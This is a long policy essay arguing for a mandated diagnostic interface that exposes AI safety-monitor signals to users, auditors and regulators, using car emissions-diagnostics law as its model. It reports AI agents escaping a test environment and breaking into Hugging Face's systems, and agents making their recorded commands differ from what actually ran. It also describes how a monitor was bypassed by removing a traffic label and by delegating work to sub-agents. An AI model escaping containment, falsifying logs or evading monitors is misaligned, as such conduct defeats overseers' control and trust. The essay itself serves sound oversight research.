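Several people have proposed graded access to AI systems. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argues that developers should let outsiders use a model through a controlled interface that limits what they can do with it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors who can only send prompts miss too much and also need the model's internals and documentation. Europe's Digital Services Act already provides graded access to social media data. Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can request data from the largest platforms to study specific risks, and a platform can ask for changes to the request to protect security or trade secrets.

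These approaches can be combined once each signal has its own list of readers. The table below shows one way to assign them. "Accident alarms" concern an agent that misreads its instructions or breaks something, and "misuse alarms" concern what a person seems to be trying to do.

| Signal | User | Deployer | Independent auditor | Researcher | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal flags | Own requests, at once | Own traffic, at once | All, with the records behind them | Own test requests, plus monthly totals | Monthly totals, records on request | Quarterly totals |
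| Alarm counts | Accident alarms at once, misuse alarms if the account is restricted | Accident alarms at once, weekly misuse totals | All, pending and confirmed | Monthly totals by category, with noise | Exact daily counts | Quarterly totals, with noise |
| Probe scores | No | No | Yes, on site | On test prompts only | In an investigation | No |
| Logs | Own conversations | Own traffic | Random sample, on site | Only from users who agree | Specific cases, with legal authority | No |
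| Activations | No | No | Recomputed on site | On test prompts, on site | Through staff or auditors on site | No |

Refusal flags can go to users and deployers immediately because both can already see that no answer came. The nursing student needs to know whether a filter or the model declined so that she can reword the question or appeal, and the deployer needs the same information to decide what its software should show her. Auditors need every flag and the record behind it to check that the provider applies the legal definition. Researchers can learn a lot from their own test requests, and monthly totals let them compare periods. A regulator mostly needs trends, and can ask for records when a trend looks odd. Quarterly totals are enough for the public.

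Accident alarms should reach the user and the deployer at once because both want the agent to stop. It is harder to decide who should see misuse alarms. Users should hear about one if the provider restricts their account over it, since they can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. Anyone with a credit card can become a deployer, so an attacker could read whatever a deployer can. Weekly totals, with small counts hidden or blurred, let an honest deployer see that it has a problem without revealing to an attacker which prompt worked. The provider could name individual end users to the deployer after a person has reviewed the case.

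Auditors also need the pending alarms so they can see how many the second check rejects. Researchers can study trends from monthly totals that are deliberately imprecise, without learning about any individual. The regulator should get exact daily counts, because a sudden drop may mean someone has switched a monitor off. The public totals should come with the monitor's error rates and coverage, or they will mean very little.

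Users, deployers and the public shouldn't get probe scores, since scores are the most useful signal for evasion and nobody can compare them between companies. An auditor needs them to recalculate the provider's error rates. Researchers can work with scores on a fixed set of test prompts, with a limit on how many variations they may try. The regulator needs scores mainly to understand a particular failure, so it should request them during an investigation.

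Users should have their own logs, including the list of what an agent did for them, just as a driver should have the data from her own car. Deployers already hold most of the logs from their own products and need the rest to answer complaints. An auditor can work from a random sample with names removed, on the provider's premises. Researchers have no similar need to read strangers' conversations, so they should rely on users who agree to take part. The public has no good reason to see any logs. A regulator may need a complete log after a serious incident, but should have to get legal authority for each case, as it would to read someone's mail.

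Most readers would have little use for activations, even if they were harmless. At a million numbers per token and two bytes per number, a 500-token answer produces a gigabyte. Auditors can recompute the activations when needed by replaying the exact text on the provider's machines, as Oldfield and colleagues did with their models. Researchers can do the same with test prompts, or use open-weight models. The regulator should send people to the data instead of collecting a copy, which would be an attractive target for thieves.

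Auditors and regulators would therefore see the full record for a code such as M0310, with its scores, thresholds and stages. A user whose answer the provider withheld would see only the category and a way to appeal.

### Assessors inside the company

Much of the access in the auditor's column depends on working on site. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work, usually in the developer's offices. Nuclear power and banking already use on-site inspectors. Working on site limits the security risk because the evaluators use the company's own computers and nothing sensitive has to leave the building.

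METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting removed the label, so the traffic was no longer monitored. The system also missed every call that an agent delegated to a sub-agent. METR described the labeling flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. A coverage ratio probably wouldn't have revealed it either, since unlabeled traffic could drop out of both the numerator and the denominator.

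A reported number can have the same weakness, because even a tiny unmonitored share of traffic can contain the most dangerous work. OpenAI said that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. In July 2026, its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity tests on which OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running.

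METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, mostly with AI help, using around $400,000 of computing. They estimated that 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands and outputs differ from what had happened. Anyone reading those logs through a remote interface would have had trouble noticing this. But even on site, the evaluators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

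Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would get whatever they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. The developer could remove sensitive details from a report, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the removals affect the conclusions. Contracts could require evaluators to wait before taking a job with a competitor, to stop them from carrying secrets there, much as some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

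The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such assessments, which are still voluntary. Charnock and colleagues concentrate on how developers use AI internally, while a diagnostic interface would mostly cover customers' traffic. Extending the assessments to that traffic would let assessors see private conversations, so the table limits auditors to samples with names removed. There are also few qualified evaluators, so a rule requiring a resident team at every developer would be hard to meet for some time.

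A remote interface can report every day with little effort, but its reports will reflect any mistakes the provider made when deciding what to count. Embedded assessors can find those mistakes, though their findings go out of date as the system changes. It would make sense for assessors to test the interface by sending known bad traffic through the live system and checking that the right counters increase.

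A mandate should not let developers withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings, which is one of the safeguards for developers that Charnock and colleagues suggest a contract could include. That option may persuade a nervous company to try a voluntary pilot, but under a legal duty it would let the company with the worst results keep them to itself.

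## Assigning liability for what the interface shows or hides

Once outsiders can read a monitor's alarms, some of those alarms will end up in court. Four kinds of failure could lead to a claim, and cars offer a precedent for each:

| Liability for | Car precedent | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A defective diagnostic | A warning light that comes on too late | A monitor that misses far more attacks than its certified rate |
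| A false certificate | Honda's alleged undisclosed shutoffs, Volkswagen's test-detecting software | A provider that hides which traffic its monitor skips |
| The harm itself | Injury suits after crashes | Suits by injured people and their families |
| An ignored alarm | GM's delay in reporting a deadly ignition switch | A flag that a provider or deployer saw and did nothing about |

A regulator can prove in a laboratory that the diagnostic is defective before anyone gets hurt. To prove that a certificate is false, it has to compare what the company wrote with what the company knew. Car emissions cases offer little guidance on liability for the harm itself, because nobody can trace one person's asthma to one car's exhaust. Harm from an AI model could be easier to trace if the injured person's lawyers have the whole conversation.

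### Failing the test with clean exhaust

Title 13, section 1968.5 of California's regulations sets out how the California Air Resources Board deals with defective diagnostics. If Board staff test ten cars of one class and the warning light fails to come on at the required emission level in five or more, the whole class fails, even if its cars meet the emission standards on average. When recall isn't mandatory, the Board cannot consider average emissions in choosing a remedy.

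Suppose 98% of the cars of one model emit half the legal limit, and the other 2% have dead converters and emit ten times the limit. The average is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.69 of the limit, so the model passes. But if 100,000 of these cars are on the road, 2,000 drivers are polluting heavily without a warning light. More converters will fail as the cars age, and a regulator that had to wait for the average to exceed the limit would act years late.

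The same rule would be even more useful for AI, where serious harm is so rare that it would barely affect an average. A provider with a broken monitor couldn't defend itself by pointing out that nobody had yet used its model to hurt anyone.

California also ties the remedy to the size of the failure. With some exceptions, the Board must order a recall if the light is still off when emissions reach twice the level that should turn it on. A catalyst monitor that must react at 1.75 times the emission standard would therefore face a recall if it hadn't reacted by 3.5 times. An AI monitor with a certified miss rate of 10% might get a fault code when its actual rate reaches 15%, as suggested earlier, and a mandatory fix at 30%. The fix would be easier than a car recall because the provider hosts the monitor.

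California exempts a maker from a mandatory recall if the part failed in a way the maker could not reasonably have foreseen. This exception would work badly for AI. Parts wear out in a limited number of ways, but attackers invent new methods every week, so a provider could call almost any miss unforeseeable. The exception should probably expire for each attack method a few weeks after somebody reports it.

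### Warranties, tampering and certificates

Federal law (42 U.S.C. 7541) makes carmakers guarantee their emission controls. The basic warranty lasts two years or 24,000 miles, but the warranty on the catalytic converter, the electronic emissions control unit and the onboard diagnostic device itself lasts eight years or 80,000 miles. The maker must also pay for repairs if a properly maintained car fails an official emission test during the warranty and the owner would face a penalty as a result.

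A carmaker may have to buy the owner a new catalytic converter each time the warning light comes on for a worn one within eight years, which gives the carmaker a reason to want fewer alarms. An AI provider that owed its customers refunds for every confirmed alarm would be similarly tempted to raise the alarm threshold. A warranty should therefore cover the monitor's performance, for example by requiring the provider to compensate a deployer fined by a regulator because the monitor had stopped working. Such a warranty would still need independent tests of when the monitor reacts.

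Under 42 U.S.C. 7522, nobody may knowingly disable emission controls after a car's sale, and nobody may sell parts whose principal effect is to bypass them. Civil penalties started at up to $25,000 per vehicle for manufacturers and dealers and $2,500 for others, and have since risen with inflation. An AI version could apply to a deployer that removes a required monitor or a business that sells a tool for doing so. The car law allows temporary disabling for repairs, and an AI law would need a similar exemption for safety testing. The AI ban should also cover only monitors the law requires, because providers let customers turn off other filters for good reasons. For open-weight models, a tampering ban might be the only option, and it would be very hard to enforce against someone running the model at home.

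False certificates call for heavier penalties than honest defects. When the California Air Resources Board sets penalties, it must consider whether the manufacturer gave complete and accurate information at certification and whether it reported the fault itself. AI models have no such certificate, so the nearest American equivalent to a rule against false certification is the consumer deception law enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly including records of safety incidents and safeguards. A provider that advertised a monitor while its own records showed the monitor failing could be in trouble in such an investigation, even if no user had been hurt.

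### Flags that are already evidence

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Their claims include wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their complaint says OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but never ended the conversation. The parents also allege that OpenAI could have blocked such exchanges with technology it used for copyright requests.

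In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

The San Francisco court has since put Raine and similar cases under one judge. There were 12 cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and 33 by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The judge approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August, and the cases are still open. The plaintiff in one of the newer suits alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications in 2025, according to Tech Observer.

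A juror in the Raine case could easily read the 90% confidence score as a 90% chance that Adam was in danger, though a raw score doesn't necessarily mean that.

Flags are even more central to the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people there, six of them at the secondary school, and then herself. The survivors' suits, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) describes them, allege that:

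1. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account about eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and attack planning".
2. An internal safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended telling the police.
3. In June 2025, company leaders overruled the team and only closed the account.
4. She then opened another one.

OpenAI acknowledges that it banned the account and didn't tell the police, but says the threat didn't meet its threshold for telling them. It also denies the plaintiffs' claim that its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, controlled the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

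In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports two of the company's main arguments: that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games, and that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT had played a similar role. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The motion was still pending in early December.

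The records may also help the defense. In the version of the motion unsealed on December 7, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. OpenAI presents the refusals as safeguards that worked, but a plaintiff could argue that they were more than 1,800 warnings about one person. The count also leaves out any dangerous requests that ChatGPT answered.

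OpenAI's position looks simpler where no such flag is at issue. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI has to defend a decision its staff made after reading the conversations.

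### Europe's disclosure rule

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Each member state must write it into national law. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and lets individuals claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data. Claimants must prove a defect, the damage and a link between them, but not that the company was careless.

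Two articles make that easier. Under Article 9, someone who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered;
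- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

When a product is so complex that proving a defect or a causal link would be excessively difficult, a court can also presume either or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a family alleges that a chatbot's self-harm monitor failed. The family can ask for the provider's coverage figures and alarm logs, but the duty to disclose covers only evidence the provider has, so a provider that never ran a monitor has no logs to disclose. A legal duty to run the monitor would largely solve this problem, because a provider without one would have broken a safety requirement and the court would presume a defect.

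The directive's scope is somewhat uncertain. Its preamble excludes pure information, such as the content of an e-book, and a provider might argue that a harmful answer is information and not a malfunction. This would resemble OpenAI's First Amendment argument. A monitor that stopped running would be easier to describe as defective software.

### Whether it pays not to look

These cases suggest an objection to a mandatory interface. If a recorded alarm proves that the company knew about a danger, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to record fewer alarms.

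American law on child sexual abuse material has a similar problem. 18 U.S.C. 2258A requires online services to report such material when they know about it, but expressly doesn't require them to search for it. In 2023, Facebook filed about 17.8 million reports and Apple filed 267, according to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives them. The services differ in how people share pictures, among other things, but a gap that large must partly reflect how hard each company searches. Facebook's total also shows that some companies search even though the law doesn't require it.

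An invented example shows how the incentive works. Suppose a provider's customers would cause ten serious injuries a year, each worth $10 million in damages. A monitor would flag eight of the ten beforehand, and acting on the alarms would prevent four of those eight. If the provider has a 10% chance of losing a suit over an injury it never saw coming and a 60% chance when a flag is on record, its expected damages are:

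| Legal rule | Doesn't look | Looks but ignores alarms | Looks and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag counts as knowledge | $10 million | $50 million | $26 million |
| The same, plus a duty to monitor | $60 million | $50 million | $26 million |
| The same, plus a safe harbor for prompt action | $10 million | $50 million | $6 million |
| Courts can't use flags | $10 million | $10 million | $6 million |
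| Duty to monitor and safe harbor together | $60 million | $50 million | $6 million |

In the first row, the provider that looks and acts on what it finds prevents four injuries and pays $16 million more for doing so. The objection therefore holds for a rule that does nothing but punish knowledge.

A duty to monitor changes this by making a provider that fails to look for a problem as liable as one that knows about it. The table assumes that a provider without the required monitor also has a 60% chance of losing. Car law already works partly this way. One factor for a penalty under section 1968.5 is whether the maker "should reasonably have discovered" the fault. In 1983, a federal court told GM that a carmaker can't avoid its recall duties by declining to decide whether a defect affects safety. GM later paid $900 million to settle a federal criminal case after admitting that, from 2012 to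 2014, it had failed to tell regulators about the deadly ignition switch.

Some plaintiffs already fault AI companies for looking too late. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by four advocacy groups, alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped their test environment in July. An ignorance defense is also weaker when the provider keeps conversations, because a plaintiff's expert can later run a monitor on them and show what it would have caught. The provider could respond by deleting conversations sooner, so a duty to monitor needs a minimum retention period, which would reduce users' privacy.

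A safe harbor protects a company that responds properly, even if someone still gets hurt. In the table, it makes looking better than not looking by only $4 million, so a provider whose monitor and reviewers cost more than that would still prefer not to look. It can also encourage companies to report everything. US banks, which must report suspicious transactions and are legally protected when they do, filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal 2023. If AI providers got protection only by calling the police, they would send the police thousands of harmless conversations. Protection should depend on a prompt review and a response in proportion to what the reviewer finds.

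Federal highway law offers a precedent for keeping flags out of court. Congress found that states were reluctant to compile lists of dangerous intersections because crash victims' lawyers could use them, so it barred such lists from evidence under 23 U.S.C. 409. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003 but read it to protect only information that an agency compiled or collected for the federal safety program, so the police's original accident reports remain available.

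A blanket ban on using AI flags as evidence would go too far. In the table's fourth row, a provider that ignores every alarm pays no more than one that never looked. If the ban applied to both sides, it would also keep OpenAI from citing its 1,800 refusals. It would make more sense for courts to protect only a provider's own study of where its monitors fail, so that engineers can write it frankly, and to admit the original alarm and the record of how staff responded.

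The best combination is probably a duty to run the required monitors and a safe harbor for providers that act on what the monitors flag, because it gives providers a reason to do both. The ranking of the options would hold even if the invented percentages were far off, as long as courts treat an ignored flag much more harshly than an honest miss.

### A fertilizer question

Suppose a farm-supply chain runs a chatbot on a developer's model. A customer's questions about storing fertilizer trigger a pending alarm for explosives. Of every 100 such alarms, 99 come from people with ordinary farming questions. Three weeks later, the customer injures a neighbor with a homemade bomb, and the neighbor sues.

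The developer's lawyers would point out that the alarm was almost certainly false. That doesn't settle whether ignoring it was reasonable. Judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a company is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. Suppose one in 100 people with real plans goes on to cause a $10 million injury, and a review would prevent half of those injuries. Reviewing one alarm is then worth

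0.01 × 0.01 × $10,000,000 × 0.5 = $500.

If a reviewer needs ten minutes and costs $10, the developer should review every alarm, even though 99% are false.

Calling the police about every alarm, by contrast, could cost more than it saves. Suppose each visit to an innocent farmer costs $2,000 in police time and distress. For each person with real plans, the 99 false alarms cost 99 × $2,000 = $198,000, while the expected benefit is 0.01 × $10,000,000 × 0.5 = $50,000. If a review first removes 98 of the 99 false alarms, the cost falls to $2,000 and the call becomes reasonable. A pending alarm therefore creates a duty to check, but a duty to warn arises only when the alarm is much more reliable.

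The developer's liability depends on how it handled the alarm. The safe harbor should apply if a reviewer read the conversation within a day, followed the procedure and wrongly judged it harmless, but not if the alarm sat unread for three weeks. If the monitor had raised no alarm, that one miss would prove little, since a monitor with an 80% detection rate misses one case in five. The neighbor would need test results showing that the monitor usually performed below its certified rate.

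The chain would ordinarily have seen only a weekly total of misuse alarms, and it would have learned nothing from one more among dozens. But if the developer confirmed the alarm, named the customer and asked the chain to suspend him, a chain that did nothing for three weeks would carry much of the blame, because by that stage the alarm was right about half the time. If the chain had sent its traffic through an unmonitored API to save money, its liability would be closer to that of a garage that removes a catalytic converter. The developer would also have to explain why it hadn't noticed the drop in coverage.

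The customer is liable for the bombing whatever the companies did, but he probably can't pay $10 million, so the neighbor sues the companies too. Under the EU directive, the customer's crime wouldn't reduce what a manufacturer owed the neighbor if a defect in its product had also caused the injury.

The 99 farmers need protection as well. A developer worried only about the neighbor's lawsuit could close all 100 accounts and claim to have acted promptly. The safe harbor should cover a short pause and a review, but not closing an account or reporting a user to the police before a person has read the conversation.

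## Writing the mandate into law and phasing it in

A safe harbor works best alongside a duty to run monitors, so lawmakers have to write that duty into law. The federal statute on car diagnostics is a useful model because it has worked since 1990, even as engines, sensors and emission limits have changed.

### Who decides what

Congress decided what a car's diagnostics must do. It left the numbers to regulators, who left the plugs and codes to engineers. SAE International, the former Society of Automotive Engineers, publishes the standards for the connector (J1962) and the fault codes (J2012). ISO, the international standards organization, publishes the communication protocol that American cars have had to use since the 2008 model year. An AI law could divide the work in a similar way:

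| Who decides | For cars | For AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The four functions and open access to the port | Which companies must run monitors, for which harms, and who may read the results |
| Regulator | Emission multiples such as 1.5, minimum ratios such as 0.336, starting dates | Permitted error rates, minimum coverage, the secret test set, starting dates |
| Standards body | Connector, protocol, code numbers | Field names, code numbers, formats for hashes and signed records |

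Standards committees include many engineers from the companies that must follow the standards. That does little harm when they choose the shape of a plug, but they shouldn't decide how many attacks a monitor may miss.

EPA borrows most of its diagnostic rule from California, so it does not have to write hundreds of pages of its own. eCFR's *§ 86.1806-17 Onboard diagnostics* requires cars from model year 2017 onward to meet the text California approved in July 2013, with a list of exceptions. A newer section, reproduced by J. J. Keller (2026), moves to California's 2022 text for 2027 models.

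The drawback is that the borrowed text stays the same until somebody amends the rule. A 2026 car can still meet the federal requirement by following a 2013 text. Engineering standards have the same problem. California's 2022 rule on electric-car data cites particular editions of three SAE standards, and by February 2025 CARB (2025) was telling carmakers that SAE's committees had meaningfully updated them. A thirteen-year-old text is tolerable for a connector, but AI companies sometimes change their interfaces within months. EPA's rule partly solves this by letting a maker use a later California version if it shows that the system meets the rule's intent. An AI regulator would need the same power to accept later versions, and a short deadline for using it.

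### Certifying imperfect diagnostics

California introduced its requirements gradually. According to Transport Policy's *US: On Board Diagnostics*, OBD II began with some 1994 models, covered all new gasoline cars by 1996 and reached diesels in 1997. Heavy trucks needed only a very basic system from 2007, and the full requirements phased in between 2010 and 2013. Limits can also tighten over time. In an example from the California Code of Regulations, a monitor must react before emissions reach 3 times the standard in model years 2015 to 2017, and 1.5 times from 2018.

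Some carmakers still miss the deadline, so California can certify a car whose diagnostics have a "deficiency", meaning they fall short of a particular requirement. The maker must show a good-faith effort to comply fully and as quickly as possible. It usually pays nothing for the first two deficiencies. From the third onward, it pays $50 per car for each deficiency in a major monitor, such as the catalyst monitor, and $25 for most others, up to a total of $500 per car.

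Suppose a car model has three $50 deficiencies and two $25 ones. The $50 deficiencies count first, so two of them carry no charge, and the maker pays $50 + $25 + $25 = $100 per car. On 100,000 cars, that is $10 million a year. The maker can't pay indefinitely, because it has to reapply every model year and normally can't carry a deficiency over for more than two further years, or three if the fix needs substantial new hardware.

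Regulators treat a missing monitor more harshly than a weak one. California fines a maker from the first deficiency if a required monitor is completely absent, and EPA generally won't approve the absence of a major monitor. California also won't grant a deficiency for any fault serious enough to require a recall. But a maker that discovers an unforeseeable problem after production starts can report it and ask for a retroactive deficiency. It has at least six months from the start of normal production to do so, and longer if it is still building the affected cars, up to the end of the model's calendar year. This gives the maker a reason to test its own cars early and report what it finds.

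Most of this would transfer well to AI. A provider could get a temporary deficiency for a probe that misses too many attacks in long documents, but not for having no monitor for biological weapons. The model year is harder to transfer, because AI companies release new versions throughout the year. If each release restarted the time limit, a provider could keep the same deficiency forever by renaming its model every few months. Deficiencies should therefore expire after a fixed number of calendar quarters, whatever the model is called.

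The fine also needs a new unit. A $50 fine is 0.125% of the price of a $40,000 car. For an AI provider with $10 billion in annual revenue, the same share would be $12.5 million per deficiency. California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation.

### How electric cars fell outside the rule

*California mandates standard diagnostic system for electric vehicles from MY26*, published by VASA (an Australasian association of auto technicians), explains that regulators had never required standard diagnostics for electric cars because they had tied the requirement to tailpipe emissions, which electric cars don't produce. An independent mechanic could read the emission faults of a 1996 gasoline car with any scan tool but might need the maker's own equipment to diagnose a new electric one.

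California tried to close the gap in 2022. CARB's *Final Regulation Order, Section 1962.5, Title 13, California Code of Regulations* requires electric cars to have the standard connector and report standard fault codes for the battery, motor and other propulsion parts. Carmakers can't require a login or registration to read the codes. The car must show the driver the battery's health within five menu selections, and the reported figure can't exceed the measured one by more than five percentage points. CARB needs the driver's informed consent to collect usage data from a privately owned car. The same rule would be sensible for collecting AI conversations.

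The requirement would cover 40% of each maker's electric cars in model year 2026 and all of them in 2027. Makers could choose another schedule if they earned 180 points. The scoring rewarded early work without requiring it, because each 1% of a maker's electric cars that complied earned three points in 2025, two in 2026 and one in 2027. The ordinary schedule earns 2 × 40 + 100 = 180 points. A maker with 20% ready in 2025 and 20% in 2026 would have 100 points, so it would need only 80% in 2027.

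The data rule was part of Advanced Clean Cars II, a package best known for requiring carmakers to sell more electric cars. California may set its own emission standards for new cars only if EPA waives the federal ban on state standards. EPA granted the waiver in January 2025, but on June 12 President Trump signed a congressional resolution disapproving it, and California sued.

In a May 2025 notice, CARB had already said that it would not implement the annual sales requirement but would continue to certify 2026 electric cars under the new rules. In August, CARB's *Manufacturers Advisory Correspondence (MAC) ECCD-2025-08* (2025) offered more options, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Emergency Regulations* (2025) lists as California's new rules, its previous rules or the federal standards. The Alliance complains that CARB still threatens carmakers with later enforcement unless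 they follow the new rules, which it says CARB can't legally enforce.

CARB also adopted emergency regulations to keep its older emission standards and their diagnostic requirements in effect. The list of affected sections in CARB's *Second Readoption of Emergency Amendment and Adoption of Vehicle Emissions Regulations* (2026) does not include section 1962.5, and there was no older electric-car data standard to revive. A maker presumably still has to provide the data if it chooses California's new rules, but not if it chooses the federal standards. The lawsuit was still pending in June 2026, and CARB announced further changes to the emergency rules in July, according to Clean Trucking's *CARB updating emergency emission regulations* (2026).

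In September, a federal judge stopped EPA from sending more of California's waivers to Congress for possible repeal (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The dispute is over EPA's relabeling of the waivers as "rules", which Congress can repeal through a fast procedure that generally doesn't apply to "orders" (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*). The injunction doesn't restore the waiver that Congress disapproved in 2025.

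Someone drafting an AI law could repeat both of California's mistakes. The first is tying the duty to one technology. A law that required probes on activations, or monitors that read a model's written reasoning, might no longer apply if developers changed how models work. A better law would require detection of specified harms and leave the method open. California already does this within OBD. A carmaker that introduces an emission control the rule doesn't mention must submit a monitoring plan before selling the car. An AI law could likewise require providers to submit a plan for any new kind of model or safeguard.

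The second mistake is to attach a modest data rule to a much more controversial policy. A battery-health display became uncertain because of a fight over whether people should have to buy electric cars. If Congress put an AI diagnostic interface in the same bill as limits on how fast models may improve, the interface could fail with the rest. But a small technical bill may never get a vote on its own, which is why supporters of car repair legislation are trying to attach theirs to a highway bill. A drafter who has to use a larger bill should at least give the interface its own legal authority, so that it can survive if the other provisions fail.

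### Which AI laws could carry the duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires logging for high-risk systems, comes closest to requiring runtime records. Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Neither article covers ordinary chatbot traffic.

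ISO and IEC have been developing a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which reached the formal draft stage in 2025. It covers what AI systems should be able to log and how to structure the information. The standard could help with the format, but a regulator would still have to decide which alarms are mandatory and how accurate they must be.

Frontier models come under a different part of the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that this part presumptively covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Most large developers have signed a Code of Practice on how to comply. Signatories must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and include any patterns they found while monitoring the model after release. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include activations, and the Code recommends giving them at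 least 20 business days with the model before release. This access is for testing, so it doesn't create a continuous feed.

Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026. An investigator could probably use Article 92 to examine a provider's monitors only if the provider already has them.

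State laws rely more on documents. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter. Reportable incidents include a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke the deception. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires a more detailed framework and sets a shorter reporting deadline.

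Because the framework is legally binding, a company that promised in it to monitor 99% of sessions could face a penalty for monitoring only 80%. But the company decides what to promise, and the risk of a penalty gives it a reason to promise less.

A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework that could give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The framework does not cover signals after release. More recently, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

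The three proposals in Congress differ in who would check the models. The original FRONTIER Act combined model cards, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, based on independent verifiers' work. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

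| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Applies from December 2027 | Runtime logs, for high-risk uses only |
| AI Act, frontier-model duties and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documents, tests and incidents |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Potentially runtime signals, case by case |
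| SB 53 | In force | Documents and incidents |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Documents and incidents |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary framework | Models before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Documents, audits and incidents |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Mainly evaluations before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluations, and potentially runtime signals through evaluators or standards |

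CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, and the table mostly supports this. Of the American options, the SAFE AI Act is probably the best place for a diagnostic interface, because evaluators who already work inside a company could check whether the reported numbers are true. In Europe, the Code of Practice would be easier to change than the EU AI Act.

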